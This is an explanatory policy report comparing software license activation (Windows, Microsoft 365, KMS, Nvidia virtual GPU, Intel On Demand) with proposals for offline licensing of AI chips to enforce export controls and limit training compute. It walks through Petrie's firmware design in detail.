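# Software license activation as a model for controlling AI chips, and where the comparison fails

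## What a license check is and why it has been proposed for AI chips

A license check is a built-in test of whether a product's maker still permits it to run. Software companies have long used such checks to stop people from running programs they have not paid for. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed a similar check for the specialized processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A chip with such a check would stop working or slow down unless its owner kept obtaining new permission.

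Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Word, Excel and related programs, is an ordinary example of software with a license check. According to Microsoft, activation happens during installation, when the software sends a licensing server proof of who has signed in and codes that identify the computer. After that, a process on the computer contacts the server once a day to confirm that the subscription is still active. This is a phone-home check, meaning one that depends on reaching an outside server. It must succeed at least once every 30 days. If the computer stays offline for longer, the user can view and print documents but not edit them or create new ones. The same restrictions apply when an employer withdraws the license of someone who has left. The 30-day rule is also in the subscription contract, so customers agree to the check before they encounter it.

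The check has five parts. An identity ties the permission to a particular user or machine. A request sends that identity to the maker, and the maker returns an answer. The permission has an expiry, here 30 days after the last successful contact. The last part is the consequence if the answer is no, which here is that the user can no longer edit.

When a license expires, the program stops unless the license has been renewed, whether the vendor refused the renewal or the customer disconnected the computer from the internet. If licenses never expired, a customer could keep a program running forever by staying offline, because no refusal would ever arrive.

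### Signed answers

A program also needs to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, and it usually does this by checking a digital signature. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, each signer has a pair of matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if someone has altered the message. The signatures can be trusted only while the private key stays secret, because anyone who obtained it could sign any message.

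This arrangement suits license checks because the customer's copy of the program needs only the public key. A customer who takes the program apart cannot use what is inside to make new licenses.

Google's *Licensing Overview* describes how an Android app confirms a purchase. The app sends its name and a nonce, a number used only once, to Google's software on the phone, which adds details of the user and the device and passes the request to a server. The server checks the user against purchase records, signs its answer with a private key, and sends it back. The app then verifies the signature with a public key that the developer has embedded in its code. An old answer, recorded when the license was valid, would still have a genuine signature, but the app can reject it because each request carries a new nonce.

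However, a signature protects only the answer, not the code that acts on it, which Google leaves to each app's developer. Google acknowledges that no license mechanism can completely prevent unauthorized use, and offers its service as a control on "most types of normal usage".

### The proposal for AI chips

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train AI models (fit them to large amounts of data) and to run them afterwards. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example. Like other processors, AI chips depend on firmware, the low-level software from the chip's maker that starts and controls the chip.

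In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested "operating licenses" for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A security module would make the chip's operation depend on a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. They made the comparison with software themselves, describing the arrangement as "not unlike the product licenses required to unlock proprietary software". The same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, another American research organization, described much the same idea as offline licensing, which has become the usual term.

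James Petrie then developed the idea into specific designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the circuitry, with thousands of small checking circuits spread across each chip.

All of these proposals rely on a small, digitally signed file, here called a chip license, that permits one particular chip to do a stated amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a temporary password. The chip license has all five parts of the software check. The identity is a number fixed in the chip. The owner requests a license from an authorizer, meaning whoever holds the private key that signs licenses,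 and the chip checks the license's signature using a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change. The license usually expires after a set amount of work rather than on a set date. When the chip has used up its allowance, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the owner supplies another license.

"Offline" means that the chip never has to connect to the internet. Its owner can send the request out and bring the signed answer back by email or on a storage device. The authorizer therefore has no direct connection to the chip, and Petrie gives this as the reason for building the 2025 design around expiry. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that sits behind shielding in an unknown place, but a chip that stops by default doesn't need one.

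Chip makers have some commercial experience with hardware licenses. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of an Intel processor. It shows that a processor can read a license and act on it. It is weaker evidence that licensing would work as a way to control AI chips, because the licenses cover only some of the processor's functions and a buyer would cheat only to save a fee. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing for AI chips as nascent.

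### Why governments want control after the sale

The demand for such a check comes largely from export controls, laws that require sellers to get government permission before shipping certain goods abroad. The American system dates from 1949, when the United States and its allies wanted to keep the Soviet Union from acquiring technology of military value, according to *Digitizing Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In October 2022 the Commerce Department broadly restricted exports of AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later.

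These controls act at the border. Exporters check each buyer against an official list of banned organizations, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024), by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, explains that buyers can evade the list by using shell companies. Setting up a new one takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while officials can need years to uncover it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler created a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The chips worked as well there as they would have anywhere else. The paper reports that, as of December 2024, no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorized user from running an AI chip after export.

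Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also described a new Nvidia technology for detecting where chips are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses a bill that would require security mechanisms, possibly including location checks, on exported AI chips. A chip license is meant to stop a chip from running, which knowing its location does not do.

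A license check would not by itself have exposed the Malaysian company. A company that can deceive a reseller can also apply for chip licenses and pass them on to wherever the chips have gone. But under Petrie's 2024 proposal, it would have to keep filing false applications for as long as the chips were in use. The government could refuse at each renewal, whereas an export control gives it only one chance to refuse. If an inspector ever found the chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for them.

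A chip license is a file that the chip reads. O'Gara and colleagues stress that it is unrelated to an export license, which is a legal permission that officials grant a company to ship goods and has no effect on how the goods work. A government could issue either without the other, but it could also link them. Aarne and colleagues suggested that firmware on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling might include an early form of operating license tied to the terms of the export license.

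Such a link would let officials change their decisions about chips after delivery. American policy has changed recently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) records that in January 2026 the government reopened a path for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than the H100, while members of Congress took a growing interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips through cloud services. Shipment rules do little to control remote use, because a customer who rents a chip over the internet never takes it across a border.

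Supporters add that checks after sale could make export controls less sweeping. Fist and colleagues argue that officials restrict whole categories of shipment, and so block many harmless buyers, because they cannot see who holds a chip after it is exported. O'Gara and colleagues, who are more cautious, expect that governments would need extremely high confidence in the checks before rolling back existing controls. They think it more feasible that the checks would keep controls from being extended to more countries.

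Chips are an attractive point of control because training the most capable AI models takes so many of them, and because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, typically used more than 100,000 H100s to train one, according to O'Gara and colleagues in 2025. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would be less than 3 percent of such a cluster. A check could therefore be useful even if a skilled owner defeated it on a few chips, so long as the method was too slow or expensive to repeat on thousands. This advantage shrinks over time because, as Fist and colleagues point out, better chips and algorithms keep lowering the amount of hardware needed to reach any given level of capability.

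### Two aims

Proposals for chip licenses often merge two aims: disabling chips held by people who aren't allowed to have them, and limiting how much AI training anyone does, including lawful owners.

One aim of a license check is to disable diverted chips. Castro (2024), a critic of the idea, gives an example in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, in which Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a technology company in India, which resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could then refuse to issue further licenses, and the chips would become useless. Castro objects that foreign buyers would not tolerate an American power to shut down their computers. To disable diverted chips, the authorizer has to know who holds each chip, but not what the chip is computing. Honest owners could receive their licenses almost automatically, and the scheme need only cover exports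 that carry a real risk of diversion.

Limiting training requires much more, because licenses have to cover chips at home as well as abroad and the authorizer needs to know something about how owners use them. The same chip can train a new model or answer questions from users of an existing one, and a license that only counts a chip's work does not show whether the chip worked alone or with 100,000 others. Aarne and colleagues therefore pair operating licenses with "verification", in which a chip's user proves to an outside party a claim about the chip's use, such as the amount of computation in a training run. An owner who refused a legally required verification could lose the license. Petrie's 2024 proposal would let regulators withhold licenses more broadly if they learned that a new AI system had very dangerous capabilities.

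The merging of export controls with limits on AI training goes back to the government's own request. When the Commerce Department tightened its export rules in October 2023, it invited proposals for hardware that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models" and offered possible exemptions from the controls in return. Petrie's 2024 paper also combines the two. Its title mentions export controls, and the first sentence of its abstract is about preventing unregulated training of dangerous models.

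Huang's testimony about smuggling is a reason to want a way to disable diverted chips, but it has no bearing on whether a regulator should ration the computing of a company that bought its chips legally. A design that reliably shuts off stolen chips also might not help measure a training run.

The proposers do not claim that existing software or hardware licenses could be used unchanged. Aarne and colleagues warn that commercial versions of these security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and would need hardening before anyone relied on them to enforce export controls. Some cheating is tolerable for a software company, which loses a sale each time, but may not be for a government trying to keep a rival from training a frontier model. It is still unsettled which parts of the license check work when the chip is in a building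 the authorizer cannot enter and its owner may be a large company or a state with strong reasons to keep it running.

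## How software activation works online and offline

For decades, software vendors have run license checks on computers they never see, including some that never connect to the internet. Each vendor must decide how to identify a machine, how long the software may run without new approval from the vendor, and what to do when the machine's parts change. A license check for AI chips would raise the same questions.

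### Activating one computer

Activation is the step in which a product obtains proof from its maker that this copy or device may run. Microsoft described it in unusual detail for Windows XP, released in 2001. The buyer of a boxed copy typed in a product key, a code unique to that copy, and Windows turned it into a product ID that identified the copy. To identify the computer, Windows calculated a second number, the hardware hash, from ten pieces of information about the machine, including its processor type, amount of memory, hard drive and network adapter.

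A hash is a number computed from other data by a formula that nobody can reverse to recover the original. To protect privacy, Microsoft kept only a small part of each result. The processor's serial number, for example, contributed six bits, which can take only 64 values, and people had bought more than 100 million PCs the year before. Two different computers could therefore have the same hardware hash. Microsoft accepted this because it only wanted to detect when one copy was used on many machines. A chip license has to work on only one particular chip, so it needs an identifier that no other chip shares.

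The product ID and the hardware hash together made up the Installation ID. To activate online, the computer sent this ID to Microsoft and received a signed file, called a digital certificate. Windows then checked at each login that it was still running on the same or similar hardware, in case someone had copied the entire hard disk to another PC.

This comparison had to allow for repairs and upgrades. On an ordinary desktop computer with its original network adapter, Windows asked for reactivation only when six or more of the other values had changed. If the adapter was new, or the computer had never had one, four changes were enough. In one of Microsoft's examples, an owner replaces the motherboard, processor, video adapter and CD drive, doubles the memory and adds a second hard drive, and Windows still treats it as the same computer. Owners who went past the limit could reactivate over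 the internet up to four times a year without speaking to anyone. At first they had to reactivate immediately, but a later update gave them three days, according to ITPro Today's *Technical details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP*.

Windows 11 also ties a digital license to the device's hardware at installation. Microsoft's *Reactivating Windows after a hardware change* explains that a significant change, such as a new motherboard, breaks the match. An owner who has linked the license to a Microsoft account can then sign in, pick the device from a list and reactivate it. Microsoft's *Appendix* on activation data lists what a computer sends, including a hash of the product key, the computer's make and model, details of its startup firmware, and a hash of the hard disk's serial number. The penalty for not activating is mild. TechRadar's *Working on the go?* mentions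 watermarks on the screen and restrictions on some features.

### A local server for organizations

An organization with thousands of computers may not want each of them to contact Microsoft for activation. Key Management Services (KMS) lets a server on the organization's own network, called the KMS host, activate them instead. An administrator first activates the host with Microsoft, using a special key. One key normally covers up to six hosts, though Microsoft can allow more.

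Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* gives the current rules, which include a minimum number of machines. Suppose an office sets up new desktop computers one at a time. Each contacts the KMS host, which adds it to a count and replies with the total. A desktop computer activates only if the total is at least 25 (for servers, the minimum is five). The 25th computer therefore activates on its first request, and the other 24 can activate when they next contact the host. The host counts only machines that have contacted it in the past 30 days.

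Once a computer has activated, it can run for 180 days without contacting the host. By default it tries to renew after seven days, and if it succeeds the 180 days start over. A computer that stays on the office network therefore nearly always has close to six months left before its activation expires.

Suppose an employee takes a laptop abroad just after a renewal and never connects to the office network. The laptop tries to renew every seven days and fails 25 times before its activation runs out on day 180. In the Windows 7 era, Microsoft then allowed another 30 days, so on day 210 the laptop would have gone into "notification mode", in which Windows reminds the user that it needs activating.

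The gap between seven days and 180 protects the customer, because a host can be out of order for months before anyone's computer is affected. But a refusal can also take up to 180 days to affect a machine that is out of contact. An authorizer that wanted to disable diverted AI chips would have to assume the full 180-day delay, because the people holding the chips would have no reason to stay in contact.

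KMS also relies heavily on trust. The organization runs the server that activates its computers, and Microsoft deals with that server rather than with each machine. This is reasonable when the customer has signed a contract and wants to honor it. A government trying to limit a company's AI training could hardly let the company run the server that grants permission.

### Machines that never connect

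Some computers have no internet connection, often for security reasons. Their owners can activate software offline by carrying the request and the answer by hand.

For Windows XP, the owner did this by telephone. The screen displayed the Installation ID as a 50-digit number, which the owner read out to a customer service representative. The representative read back a 42-digit Confirmation ID for the owner to type in. The signed certificate and accompanying data used online came to about 9 kilobytes, far too much to dictate, so the Confirmation ID held only an activation key and some check digits to help catch mistakes.

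The procedure today is similar but uses a website instead of the telephone. According to Microsoft's instructions, the offline computer displays its Installation ID. On another device, the owner opens Microsoft's Product Activation Portal, passes a test meant to keep out automated programs, signs in and enters the ID. The portal returns a Confirmation ID, which the owner types into the offline computer.

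Microsoft moved its automated telephone service to this portal on December 3, 2025, saying that the new process was more secure and would help prevent fraud. Under the old system, an owner could activate Windows without using the internet, as Windows Latest's *Windows 11 activation method* (2026) notes. Now someone has to go online and sign in with an account, though the computer being activated can stay offline. Microsoft says that it uses the account only to control access to the portal and does not attach it to the license. Windows still displays a telephone number during activation, but Microsoft's *Product activation for Windows* tells users to visit the portal instead of calling.

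The offline exchange is the part of Windows activation closest to what Petrie and others propose for AI chips. It shows that a vendor can authorize a machine it has no connection to, and that an ordinary customer can manage the steps. But the owner of a permanent Windows license normally does this once, and again only after a major hardware change. A chip license would keep expiring, so the owner would have to repeat the exchange for as long as the chip was in use. With thousands of chips, typing in the numbers by hand would be impossible, so the requests and responses would have to be transferred as files, many at a time.

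### Licenses lent from a pool

Nvidia already does something like this for customers of its virtual GPU software. Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units. The software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the same physical server, share a GPU. Each machine's share is called a virtual GPU and requires a license.

The customer buys a pool of licenses, which a license server lends out. According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a virtual machine by default borrows a license when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. Administrators can also tie the loan to when a user logs in and out. A company with 100 single-GPU licenses could set up 300 virtual machines, as long as no more than 100 ran at once. Unlike Windows activation, which is tied to a particular computer, the pool limits how many machines use the software at the same time.

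If a virtual machine loses power without shutting down properly, it never returns its borrowed license, and the server keeps the license reserved for that machine for seven days. Nvidia (2025) warns that a customer who often switches machines off this way can run out of licenses, and advises shortening the loan period. Shorter loans free up licenses sooner, but the machines then have to renew more often, and their licenses expire sooner if the server fails.

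Customers can use a license server that Nvidia runs in the cloud or one inside their own data center. The on-site server has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator has to download the licenses from Nvidia's website and upload them to the server by hand. If a machine cannot reach either kind of server, the administrator can install a license file on the machine itself. Customers can also connect as many as nine on-site servers so that another takes over if one fails, according to Nvidia's guide to the system.

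In recent versions, the file that an administrator loads onto an on-site server is valid for three years from the date of download, a limit Nvidia introduced as a security measure. Virtual machines at an isolated site may have to renew with the local server every few days or hours, but the site needs a new file from Nvidia only once every three years, so Nvidia rarely has a chance to refuse.

Nvidia's *Licensing* describes how the version of its software for AI and other heavy computing slows down without a license. A virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops "to an idle level". A machine that has a license but loses contact with the license server normally has seven days before the slowdown begins. In both cases, full performance returns as soon as the machine gets a valid license.

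Older versions of Nvidia's software cut the performance of unlicensed machines in stages. Version 16 limited them to 15 frames per second after 20 minutes and to 3 after 24 hours. After 24 hours, CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets programs use a GPU for general calculation, also stopped working. Slowing a machine down first gives its administrator a chance to notice and fix the problem before the machine becomes useless.

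Nvidia's documentation includes a sample status report for an H100 AI chip with a valid license that expires the next day, so expiring licenses are not unusual in data centers that use AI chips. But the license covers the virtual GPU software, not the right to use the chip, and software carries out the check. For some other uses of its virtual GPU products, Nvidia relies on the contract alone. In those cases no machine borrows a license, but the status report still describes the product as licensed.

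### Intel's licenses for processor features

Intel put the check into the processor itself. Its Intel On Demand program, originally called Software Defined Silicon, let buyers of certain Xeon server processors pay to switch on features that were already in the chip but disabled. Most of these features were accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as moving or analyzing data. Intel offered both a one-time license for a feature and a metered plan based on use.

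The exchange resembled offline activation. According to Lenovo's *Enabling Intel On Demand Features*, a customer who ordered a feature for a Lenovo server received an authorization code by email. The customer then read the processor's identification number and entered it on Lenovo's website, along with the code and the server's serial number. The website produced an activation key file, which the customer installed on the processor. The customer then turned the server off and on again and uploaded a status report. If a processor later failed, the customer could enter the numbers of the old and new processors on the website and get a key that transferred the features to the new one.

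According to the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs-driver-intel_sdsi* (2022), the processor stored two files in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off: a certificate containing a key, and the license for a particular feature. The processor's hardware used the certificate to check that the license was genuine, and changed its settings only if it was. The processor could also report which licenses it held and how much the customer had used the licensed features.

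Intel On Demand is closer to a chip license than anything in Windows or in Nvidia's virtual GPU software, because the chip itself checks the license file and keeps a record of use. But customers did not have to renew a one-time On Demand license, so Intel had no later chance to refuse. The metered plan kept measuring use, but to charge for it rather than to cap it.

Intel introduced the program with its fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors. An Intel executive quoted in HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) compared it to the way people now buy almost everything else, including cars. Intel also argued that it would lower the initial price of the hardware. Many in the industry disliked the program and complained that Intel was in effect charging them twice for circuits already inside processors they had bought.

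The program now appears to be over. TechSpot reported that Intel archived its supporting public software on November 10, 2025, and Intel has removed most of the related documents from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concludes that Intel has abandoned the idea, but bases this on the missing software and documents, not an announcement. The article also expresses doubt that On Demand ever caught on, and mentions no fault in the license check. On Demand is therefore still a technical precedent, but it is now much weaker as the commercial precedent that O'Gara and colleagues cited in 2025.

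### Customers who mostly want to comply

All these systems are built on the assumption that most customers will follow the rules if doing so is easy. Microsoft openly aimed Windows XP activation at the "casual copier", someone who installs one copy on several computers in breach of the license, and cited an estimate that such copying made up as much as half of all software piracy. It did not ask organizations with volume licenses to activate XP. It also expected manufacturers to activate more than 80 percent of new PCs in the factory, so most buyers would never encounter the check.

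The vendors also assume that they can tolerate mistakes. When a check lets through someone who hasn't paid, the vendor loses at most the price of a license, and perhaps nothing if that person would never have bought one. Wrongly stopping a paying customer angers them and leads to a support call, and an activation outage can stop many customers at once. It therefore makes sense for vendors to err on the side of letting people carry on. Microsoft said that it had struck the balance for XP "clearly in favor of the user", and the allowance for new parts, the 180 days in KMS and Nvidia's seven days also favor the user.

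A government trying to keep AI chips from a rival may not be able to be so lenient. Still, many chip owners would be as willing to comply as most software customers are. A company that bought its chips legally and wants to keep using them has good reason to renew on time, and a grace period would keep its chips running if a server broke or an answer came late. But a chip has no way to detect why an answer hasn't arrived, so a 180-day grace period meant for honest owners would also let smugglers use their chips for 180 days.

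## How an AI chip would check a license

James Petrie's 2024 design is the clearest worked example of how software activation could apply to AI chips. Earlier reports from CNAS and RAND had described the idea only in general terms, so Petrie aimed for the simplest version that a chip maker might deliver within a year. Petrie wanted the check to cause approved owners little trouble, make the chip as hard as possible for anyone else to use, and be easy to replace with something better. Petrie did not tie the design to a particular chip, and called it a "somewhat opinionated best guess".

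The check would run in the chip's firmware, which the maker can change without redesigning any circuits. It would rely on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with firmware its maker has signed. Without secure boot, an owner could load firmware that had no license check.

### The license file

Each license applies to one chip. It contains the chip's device ID, a license ID, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The authorizer signs all three with its private key. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits, so counting cycles is a simple way to measure how long the chip has run.

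Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, would use it up in about 6.8 days. At 1.2 GHz, the license would last 9.6 days.

A license stays valid until the chip starts using it, so an owner could save licenses in case the authorizer stopped issuing them. To discourage this, the authorizer could ask for proof that a chip had used its earlier licenses before issuing more.

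The chip tests each part of a license before accepting it:

| Part of the license | Test | What the test prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | Matches the chip's own ID | Running many chips on one license |
| License ID | Is higher than that of any license the chip has used | Using a license twice |
| Allowed clock cycles | Is a reasonable number, for example not negative | Accepting a nonsensical allowance |
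| Signature | Fits the contents of the file and the authorizer's public key | Forging or altering a license |

The chip checks the signature with a copy of the authorizer's public key stored in its firmware. The chip maker signs the firmware, so the owner cannot substitute a different key.

The device ID test is stricter than the hardware check in Windows XP, which a computer could still pass after several parts were replaced. A chip's ID must match exactly. If a chip broke, its unused licenses would not work on the replacement, and the owner would have to apply for new ones.

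### From start-up to zero

For example, suppose a chip has already used license 11 and has licenses 12 and 13 in its memory. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and then looks for a license it can use. License 12 passes all four tests, so the chip permanently records that it has used license 12, adds 10¹⁵ cycles to its allowance and begins work.

The allowance then falls as the chip runs. After about 6.8 days it reaches zero and the chip halts. The chip then finds license 13, repeats the tests and resumes computing. Petrie recommends storing several licenses on the chip so that renewals interrupt work as little as possible. When license 13 runs out, the chip reports that it has none left and stops computing until the owner supplies license 14.

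The chip has to use its licenses in order. If it had used number 13 first, number 12 would have failed the second test from then on. The advantage is that the chip needs to store only the highest number it has used, however many licenses it has used.

RAND's version is less severe when a license runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as cutting the chip to 1 percent of its computing performance, similar to what happens to an unlicensed machine running Nvidia's virtual GPU software.

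In Petrie's design, switching a chip off also wastes whatever is left of its current license. An owner who restarted the chip halfway through the example license would lose 3.4 days. To save the remaining allowance, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite repeatedly but nobody outside the chip could alter, and the minimal design does not rely on such memory.

### Recording used licenses

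The test for reuse depends on the memory that holds the record. Ordinary flash memory keeps its contents when the power is off, but someone with access to the hardware can usually change them. If an owner could erase the record of license 12, the chip would accept that license again, and the owner could keep the chip running indefinitely with one file.

Petrie would therefore keep the record in eFuses, tiny fuses inside the chip that cannot be restored once blown, so the count of blown fuses can only go up. Rollback protection, which stops a chip from running outdated firmware, needs the same kind of one-way counter. A chip with that feature may therefore have some unused fuses that could record licenses.

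Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, each of which can record a single yes or no. A similar counter in Petrie's 2025 paper uses one bit per license. At that rate, a chip that ran continuously for five years on 6.8-day licenses would need about 268 bits. If it had only 100 to spare, each license would have to last at least 18 days, or about three months if it had only 20.

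Petrie therefore suggests larger allowances, so that the authorizer can issue licenses less often. But a chip that went missing just after renewal could then run for three months instead of a week. Longer licenses also waste more when a chip restarts, and frequent restarts would still use up the space for recording licenses, because each restart makes the chip begin a new license and use another bit. A chip with 20 spare bits that was restarted once a month would have no room to record another license after 20 months.

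### Requesting permission at each start

A chip without suitable memory could request fresh permission instead of keeping a record. In this version of Petrie's design, the chip generates a request at start-up that includes random data as a nonce. The owner sends the request to the authorizer, which signs it and sends it back. If the chip has prior approval, the authorizer can sign immediately. The chip checks that the answer is genuine and matches its request, then runs for a set number of operations before it has to make another request.

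Because each request has a new nonce, the chip doesn't need to keep a record of which answers it has used, as long as its random numbers don't repeat. Petrie's 2025 paper, which uses live requests in its main design, proposes a 128-bit nonce. After authorizers had issued 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce would match an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The stored license closely resembles the license file that an administrator can install on an isolated machine running Nvidia's virtual GPU software. The live request closely resembles Google's license check for Android apps, except that an app contacts the server over the internet, while a chip's owner could carry the request and the answer by hand.

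The choice between stored licenses and live requests matters most to the owner when something goes wrong. An authorizer can sign several stored licenses for each chip weeks ahead, so a chip that restarts can begin the next one immediately. It cannot answer a live request in advance, because the nonce does not exist until the chip generates it. After a power cut, every chip in a data center would need a new answer before it could resume work. The authorizer might still prefer live requests, because owners could not stockpile answers.

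### Data centers with no internet connection

Some data centers keep their chips on networks with no link to the internet. Petrie proposes that the owner of such a site collect the device IDs of its chips and send them to the authorizer by email or through a web portal. The authorizer could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves the application, it signs licenses for those chips, and the owner loads the license files onto them.

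Petrie suggests that the chip maker could distribute the signed license files from its existing servers, so that a regulator would not have to run much technical infrastructure. The maker could not create licenses itself, since only the regulator would hold the private key.

The procedure resembles offline Windows activation, but on a far larger scale. A cluster of 100,000 chips on 6.8-day licenses would use about 5.4 million licenses a year. One application could list the device IDs for the whole cluster, and one reply could contain several licenses for each chip, so the owner would not necessarily have to file millions of applications. Petrie expects owners could automate most of the work and notes that most AI chips belong to large companies, which can handle the reporting. O'Gara and colleagues are less sure, and list checking licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips as a subject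 for further research.

Live requests would be harder to manage by hand. Someone would have to take a new set of nonces out of the building at every renewal and after every restart. A security officer can easily check a list of device IDs because it stays the same from one application to the next, but nonces are random, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they conceal other information. In the 2025 design, thousands of circuits on each chip generate their own nonces. The outgoing data comes to only about 10 kilobytes, but Petrie acknowledges that it may still raise concerns about leaks, especially at isolated sites.

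### Chips already sold

A chip maker could install the licensing firmware on new chips at the factory. Chips already in use would need an update, and would keep running without a license until their owners installed it. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law if they can. If not, the US government could favor owners who have installed it when they apply to buy more chips, or the warranty could depend on it.

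Owners could prove their compliance with attestation, in which a chip signs a report of its identity and the firmware it runs. Ideally the report would also show that rollback protection now blocks the old firmware. Secure boot alone would still let the old version run, because it also has the chip maker's signature.

The incentives would work on companies that want to buy more chips or keep their warranties. Someone who already holds smuggled chips would have little reason to install the update, so it would mainly reach lawfully owned chips. It could make those chips much less useful to anyone who stole or smuggled them later, but it would not disable chips already smuggled to China.

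### Whether anyone has built it

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware would take about three months to develop, and a sturdier version six. In the best case, the firmware could be on new chips and ones already sold within a year, while a more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years. The development times are rough because chip makers do not publish the details that determine how hard the work is. Petrie compared the work to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. A license check would probably be simpler, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

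Petrie's evidence that existing chips could support the check came from an Nvidia product brief, which lists secure boot and rollback protection among the H100's features. Rollback protection requires secure memory to store the oldest permitted firmware version, so the H100 must have some secure memory. Petrie could not establish how much of that memory was free to record used licenses.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly built the design or tested it on an AI chip. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises donors, offered between $2 million and $10 million for research in the field, including prototypes of the Petrie and RAND designs. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* included the question of whether offline licensing could work on current Nvidia chips at all. It mentioned an early prototype of a location check, but none of a license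 check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said only that a firmware version for current chips "may be possible".

The best recent evidence on feasibility is Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms. Ansari classes both hardware-enforced licensing and built-in off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari is more optimistic about licensing that, like Petrie's firmware design, builds on the security features already in commercial chips, which would need engineering but no fundamental research. The survey therefore gives some support to the view that Petrie's design is feasible, but not to Petrie's timetable, which nobody has tested. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* still cited Petrie's 2024 paper for the idea that firmware licensing could reduce inspectors'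 work.

Secure boot may partly explain why there is no public prototype. The design needs chips that run only firmware signed by their maker, so outside researchers cannot load their own version onto an H100 without Nvidia's cooperation. Nvidia could also have tried the idea privately without leaving a public record. Petrie wanted independent auditors and researchers to look for flaws in any finished version, but so far they have no public version to examine.

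Developers have made more progress on related systems. One is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a more ambitious design in which a separate secure processor would enforce rules on an AI chip's use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) records a $4.1 million funding round for this work, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project led by Northrop Grumman to add a security component to an Nvidia GPU. The component would check that the surroundings were safe before enabling the GPU to process critical information.

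The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* comes closer to licensing. It presents a proof of concept in which the owner of an AI model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own computers. Protected areas inside Intel processors meter the use of the model and enforce an off-switch. The institute says the system may not be ready to deploy, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still need a remedy. The system controls the use of one model, while a chip license would control everything the chip does.

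Nvidia has begun to require a check on where its chips are. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that cloud operators outside the United States must run the company's Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies location but does not check a license.

### What the design leaves to others

Petrie does not say who the authorizer should be, but advises against choosing chip makers because they might approve licenses too readily for fear of bad publicity if they refused. The choice matters because a chip accepts any license with the right signature. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which uses offline licensing as part of a scheme for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority.

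The design also does not specify the grounds for granting or refusing a license. Petrie intended it to support export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide halt to AI training above a set amount of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on chips reporting their activity or location.

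The same license file could work with any of these policies, because it does not include the authorizer's reasons for approving it. The authorizer has to settle questions about the owner, location and purpose before signing.

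## From counting installations to limiting training compute

Software licenses count things that are easy to identify. A Windows license covers one computer, a Microsoft 365 subscription covers a user for a set time, and Nvidia's license pool limits how many virtual machines run at once. A rule on AI training would have to cover a single computation that runs on thousands of chips for weeks.

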